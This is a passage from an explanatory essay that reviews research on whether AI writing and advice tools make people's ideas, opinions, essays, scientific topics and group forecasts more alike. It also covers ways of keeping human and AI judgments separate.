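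Dong and Yakura also tested whether a model could replace a varied group of people. They gave three models a description of each participant, including age, education, first language and politics, and asked the models to write metaphors as that person. At standard settings, every pool of simulated writers was less varied than every human pool, including the pools written with AI ideation. The most varied simulated pool, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the diversity of people working alone. Having the models write in participants' native languages narrowed the gap but did not close it. More random sampling also helped up to a point. Only GPT-4o mini at its most random setting went further, but about one in seven of the words it produced at that setting was gibberish.

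### When AI ideas add variety

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect. The researchers asked 844 volunteers for creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire or a shoe. Participants first ranked a set of example ideas. In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT. Each new human idea became an example for the next people in the same condition, forming chains of 20 responses.

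People who saw many AI examples produced a more varied pool of ideas than people who saw only human ones. Their ideas were no more creative individually, as scored by a model trained on human ratings. Seeing only a few AI examples had little effect.

The results probably differ mainly because the comparison groups did. Doshi and Hauser's control group saw no one else's ideas, while Ashkinaze's saw six. Seeing those ideas made responses in the human-only chains grow more alike as the chain went on, much as the Zurich students' estimates had converged. This did not happen in the chains with many AI examples. The experiment therefore shows that AI examples can narrow a group's ideas less than human examples do, but not that people who see AI examples produce more varied ideas than people who see none.

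Two other differences may matter. Participants saw ChatGPT's ideas among other people's and then had to offer something unusual, rather than asking it for help with a task of their own. The task was also very open, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found weaker homogenization on such tasks. A model's suggestions might help a brainstorming group whose members have begun to repeat one another, but people who have not yet shared their ideas start with more variety, which the suggestions could reduce.

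### From ideas to opinions

A writing assistant can also influence which side people take. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest were split into two groups and saw suggested sentences from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is good in one group and that it is bad in the other.

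A panel of 500 judges then labelled the opinions in the posts. Compared with people writing alone, those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Accepting text to finish quickly does not fully explain this effect. Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the effect was smaller but still clear among people who spent four to six minutes on the post.

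In a survey at the end of the session, 45% of participants who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount. Few participants noticed the slant. Even among those whose view the assistant contradicted, only 30% considered its suggestions unbalanced.

In 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues extended this work to issues such as the death penalty and felon voting rights, with over 2,500 participants. The views of people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point toward the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Views also moved among those who accepted none of the suggestions, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent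 the effect.

These experiments show that assistants can shift people's opinions, but such shifts homogenize opinion across society only if many people use assistants that lean the same way. In Jakesch's experiment the two assistants leaned in opposite directions, so their users' posts moved apart. Suppose a town is evenly split over a congestion charge. If half the residents use an assistant that favours the charge and half use one that opposes it, the town may stay evenly split. If all the assistants favour it, the split might become 60 to 40 in favour. Even a shared lean does not always narrow opinion, because it can make a rare view more common.

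There is some evidence that real assistants lean the same way. *IssueBench* (2025) tested models with about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on political issues and found very similar biases across models on most issues. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models on 107 issues from the Swedish election and found larger differences. GPT usually wrote balanced text, while Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38. But no model mostly opposed any proposition, so no two models took clearly opposite sides on any issue. The choice and wording of the propositions may partly explain this, because the researchers tested them in neutral form and a proposition can be easier to support than to reject.

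Ordinary assistants probably shift their users less than the ones in these experiments. *IssueBench* also found that users can steer models to argue for any side on most issues, although strong default positions are harder to overcome. In early tests by Jakesch and colleagues, when people argued firmly against GPT-3's assigned position, its suggestions began to support their side, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder of the assigned position before each person's latest sentence. Without such a reminder, an assistant's default lean probably matters most for people who are still undecided.

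## Real-world use and the accuracy of groups

Outside experiments, people decide whether to use AI, what to ask it and how much of the answer to keep. If ordinary use homogenizes what people write, large collections of text written after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should be less varied than those written before it.

### College essays and petitions

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues studied the personal statements of 372,793 college applicants, measuring the variety of words and of ideas separately. After ChatGPT's release, the essays used more varied words, but the sentences within each essay became more alike in meaning, and so did the essays of different applicants. According to an earlier version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, the data came from four US universities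 and the changes were largest among racial and linguistic minority applicants.

Raters judged the newer essays more creative, which the researchers attribute to the richer vocabulary. The result held even when raters considered many essays together, which might have made the sameness easier to notice. If admissions officers react the same way, applicants have little reason to avoid the ideas everyone else is using.

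A comparison of essays before and after 2022 cannot show by itself that ChatGPT caused the change. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions but still let applicants write about how race had affected their lives. That could have drawn many applicants, especially minority applicants, toward similar themes. Moon and colleagues therefore also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI again made the words more varied and the ideas less varied.

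*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) analysed 81,663 applications and found that surface features of the writing converged after 2023. This is compatible with the finding of more varied words, because an essay can use a wider range of words than before and still use the same ones as other essays.

A petition website offers a better test of cause and effect, because users in only some countries had access to its AI writing tool. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in countries with and without the tool. Access to the tool raised the average embedding similarity between petitions by 0.056, from a starting level of 0.240, but did not change the petitions' outcomes.

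Before-and-after comparisons of embeddings can mislead when text length changes, so researchers who find convergence on a website need to check whether people also started writing longer or shorter texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10 words and then to longer extracts of up to 150. With one embedding model, average similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 as the extracts from the same comments grew. With another it barely changed. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' Reddit comments became more alike relative to liberals' after ChatGPT's release, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared comments of similar length.

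### Scientific papers

The largest study of AI and the variety of research is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, which Hao, Xu and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained a language model to recognize research that used AI and applied it to the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. It identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. The researchers then used embeddings to measure the range of topics in batches of papers. The range was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers, with a reduction in all six sciences.

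Individual scientists had good reason to use AI anyway. Those who used it published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Hao and colleagues found that AI research concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which probably explains much of the narrowing.

This is weak evidence about language models, because "AI" here includes all machine learning since 1980. The results for papers from 2023 onward point the same way, but the researchers call them preliminary. The study is also observational, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists who already work on popular, data-rich problems may be more likely to find machine learning useful.

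The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has lost that share of its topics. AI papers are so rare that two papers drawn at random would both be AI papers only about once in 18,000 draws. Even strong clustering among them would therefore hardly affect the variety of the whole literature.

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, tested the effect of language models more directly. They measured how much terminology randomly paired papers shared, using 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the overlap did not change after 2022. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before 2022, as researchers turned to deep learning, and this trend slowed slightly after 2021.

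Most of the apparent sharp convergence among health and life sciences papers after 2022 came from standard phrases about licences, data and authors' contributions, and it disappeared when researchers removed 105 such phrases. Still, 796 of 14,484 common words became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "emphasize." Because two random papers from a whole discipline share so few terms, this method could miss convergence among papers on the same problem.

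*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with a language model's help each covered fewer topics than other papers, and that their titles and abstracts were closer to what is typical for those topics. This could mean that their authors explained more clearly where the work belongs, not that the research was less original.

So far, scientists may have used language models more for writing than for choosing what to study. That would fit Dong and Yakura's experiment, in which AI refinement left people's ideas about as varied as before. The effect on variety could be larger if scientists also let AI choose their topics. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) had AI research systems generate 219,655 ideas. These were more concentrated than human papers in the same areas and stayed closer to their starting literature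 than later human work did.

### Forecasting with an AI assistant

None of this shows whether groups make worse judgments. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues ran an early direct test in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023 they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year, such as the number of commercial flights and the dollar-ruble exchange rate. Some people had a GPT-4-Turbo assistant instructed to follow the methods of unusually accurate forecasters. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened before. The control group had a weaker model that did not give forecasts.

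Individual error was 24% lower with the careful assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. The researchers had predicted that group accuracy would fall because people would rely on the same advice. They tested this by taking the median forecast in each group as its collective answer. The table gives average errors, in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

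| Assistant | Individual error, all six questions | Group error, all six questions | Individual error, without Bitcoin question | Group error, without Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (control) | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful GPT-4-Turbo | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, neither assistant made the group less accurate, and the biased one made it more accurate. But this depends on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many people gave answers that were far too low, perhaps because they confused computing power with Bitcoin's price. The biased assistant's users gave much higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth.

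Without that question, the careful assistant helped both individuals and the group. The biased assistant still reduced individual error by about 30%, but the group's error nearly doubled. The diversity prediction theorem allows for the same pattern when the group's forecast is an average. The likely cause is that people's errors ran in the same direction. When the researchers asked the biased assistant for its own forecasts, all six were too high, by 13% to 471%.

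The researchers had not planned to drop the Bitcoin question, and five questions are too few to settle the matter. They conclude only that the assistants did not consistently harm group accuracy. The experiment also compares strong assistants with a weak one, so it doesn't show how either group would compare with people who had no AI.

### Do crowds absorb the models' errors?

Forecasters who consult different models may still share errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro compared probability forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent judges under the effective-number formula.

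That correlation probably overstates how similar the models' reasoning is. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so when an event surprises everyone, all their errors are large and in the same direction. For example, if half of a set of events happen and two people independently forecast each one by picking random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but takes the human figure from earlier research instead of measuring it on the same questions.

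Spiro also looked for signs that the Metaculus crowd had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but they also moved toward the eventual outcomes. After Spiro adjusted for this, the movement toward the models was not statistically significant.

This null result is weak evidence that crowds are safe. If the true effect were as large as Spiro's estimate, the test would have had only about a 23% chance of detecting it. Metaculus forecasters are skilled, and their collective forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best model's, so they had little reason to defer to AI. The later forecasts were the first recorded after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old. None of the three models that Spiro tested was available then, so forecasters could have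 picked up only the errors that the tested models shared with earlier ones.

### AI as a member of the group

AI can also join a group as one of its members. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* with a game in which groups searched for a hidden word. In each of ten rounds, a player made ten guesses and received a score for how close each was in meaning to the hidden word. The best guess then went to the player in the next round. Some groups consisted only of people, some only of copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some of a random mix of both.

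The mixed groups averaged the highest score, 88, and the AI-only groups the lowest, 65. The AI players almost always searched close to the guess they had received, even when its score was poor. In AI-only games, 37% of guesses were distinct words, compared with 58% in mixed games. People were more willing to abandon a bad starting point, which gave the AI players better places to search from. The result resembles Hong and Page's relay, where similar agents get stuck in the same places.

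Groups that combined Gemini with GPT-5.1 scored 73, better than either model alone but well below the groups that included people. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, likewise found that discussion among models reduced their collective error when the models differed, but not when they were copies of the same model.

Variety alone did not produce high scores in the word game. People who played all ten rounds by themselves made the most varied guesses, with 86% different words, but scored lower than groups of people who passed on their best guesses. The mixed groups scored higher than those human groups mostly because they improved faster. The score averages all ten rounds, so early progress raises it, and the human groups had caught up by the last two rounds.

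### Keeping judgments separate

One way to keep everyone from hearing the same advice before deciding is to collect people's judgments first. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Beyond AI advice*. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The outcome is the same as a majority vote between two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

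Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 77%, and their errors are independent. The procedure would then be right about 81% of the time, more often than any person or the AI alone. Real people and AI systems share some errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

Berger and colleagues applied the procedure to ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

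Separate judgments did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and people who saw its advice often rejected it when it was correct, not because separation stopped people from copying the AI. When correct advice contradicted their own judgment, people who saw it adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the independent second person agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases. Separate judgments did worse when the AI was wrong. People who saw the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person rejected the AI's error only 47% of the time.

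Some of the gain may also come from using a second person, so a fairer comparison would use two advised people in the usual arrangement as well. The procedure also depends on people having some skill. When the AI explained its advice, separate judgments did worse in 3 of 16 comparisons, all on detecting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

### One shared AI or several local ones

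Over longer periods, AI systems also learn from people whose beliefs they have already influenced. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this loop mathematically in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. Each person receives only one noisy piece of information, at the start. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to. An AI aggregator computes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and people include its output in their next round of averaging. Everyone eventually agrees, with or without the AI, so the important question in the model is whose information shapes the final belief.

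Suppose a town has two districts, and residents have first-hand information only about traffic in their own. Each district could have a local aggregator that gets its traffic information only from that district's residents, who rely on it more than outsiders do. Or the town could have one global aggregator that gives each district a fixed weight, whichever district the question is about. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that replacing the local aggregators with the global one makes the final belief about traffic in at least one district less accurate.

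The proof depends on the assumption that uninformed people start with a belief of 0, rather than no opinion, when the correct belief about each district is 1. With a global aggregator, the final belief about a district therefore equals that district's share of total influence. The two shares add up to 1, so the two errors do too, and reducing one error increases the other by the same amount. The errors also add up to 1 with no aggregator. Local aggregators reduce both errors, which brings the total below 1, so the global aggregator must do worse than them on at least one district.

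For example, suppose one district has twice as many residents as the other, and people are three times as likely to be connected within their district as across districts. People give 30% weight to their own district's aggregator and 10% to the other's. If there is instead a single global aggregator that weights the districts equally, they give it 20%. Each aggregator puts half its weight on its own previous output.

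| Arrangement | Error about larger district | Error about smaller district | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aggregator | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Two local aggregators | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| One global aggregator | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Here the global aggregator is worse than the local ones for both districts. Compared with having no aggregator, it helps the smaller district exactly as much as it harms the larger one.

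The paper's other main result is that a global aggregator can update too quickly. Above a certain speed, essentially no choice of fixed weights improves learning across all the levels of segregation and AI use that the researchers consider, though some choices do when updating is slower. When the two groups mostly talk among themselves, an aggregator that closely follows current beliefs feeds their distortions back to them.

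The assumption of fixed weights matters most for the comparison with local aggregators. A language model can draw on doctors' writing for a medical question and on engineers' writing for a question about bridges. If a global aggregator could change its weights by topic like this, the two errors would no longer have to add up to 1, and the global aggregator might match the local ones. Another assumption is that local aggregators learn only from people with relevant information, but a real local source could learn from residents who are confidently wrong.
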